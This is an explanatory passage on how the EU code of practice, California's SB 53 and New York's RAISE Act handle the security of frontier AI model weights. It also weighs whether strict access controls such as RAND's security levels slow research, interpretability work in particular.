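The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must state which attackers its security for the most capable models should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code lists measures much like RAND's, such as a register of every place that holds the weights, limits on output, and fewer people with unrestricted access. A company may choose other measures that achieve the same aims.

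California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft that causes neither.

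New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

### Does strict access slow research?

The main objection to these controls is that they interfere with work. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND concedes that even at SL3, popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, would break the rules because it needs full access to the weights. Some of that research is meant to make models safer, so delaying it also slows progress on safety.

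RAND replies that better interfaces remove much of the conflict, because they can let many people use a model for their work while very few can copy it. Anthropic likewise says that its extra code reviews haven't significantly slowed its engineers, partly because Claude helps with routine ones. This is the company's own judgement, and it concerns changes to code, not research on the weights.

The reply is convincing for serving and fine-tuning, where the researcher needs results rather than the numbers inside the model. It is weaker for interpretability, which studies those numbers. Some of that work could use smaller models, which RAND's restrictions don't cover. The rest would have to move to servers with limited output or to the isolated room, where researchers would probably run fewer experiments.
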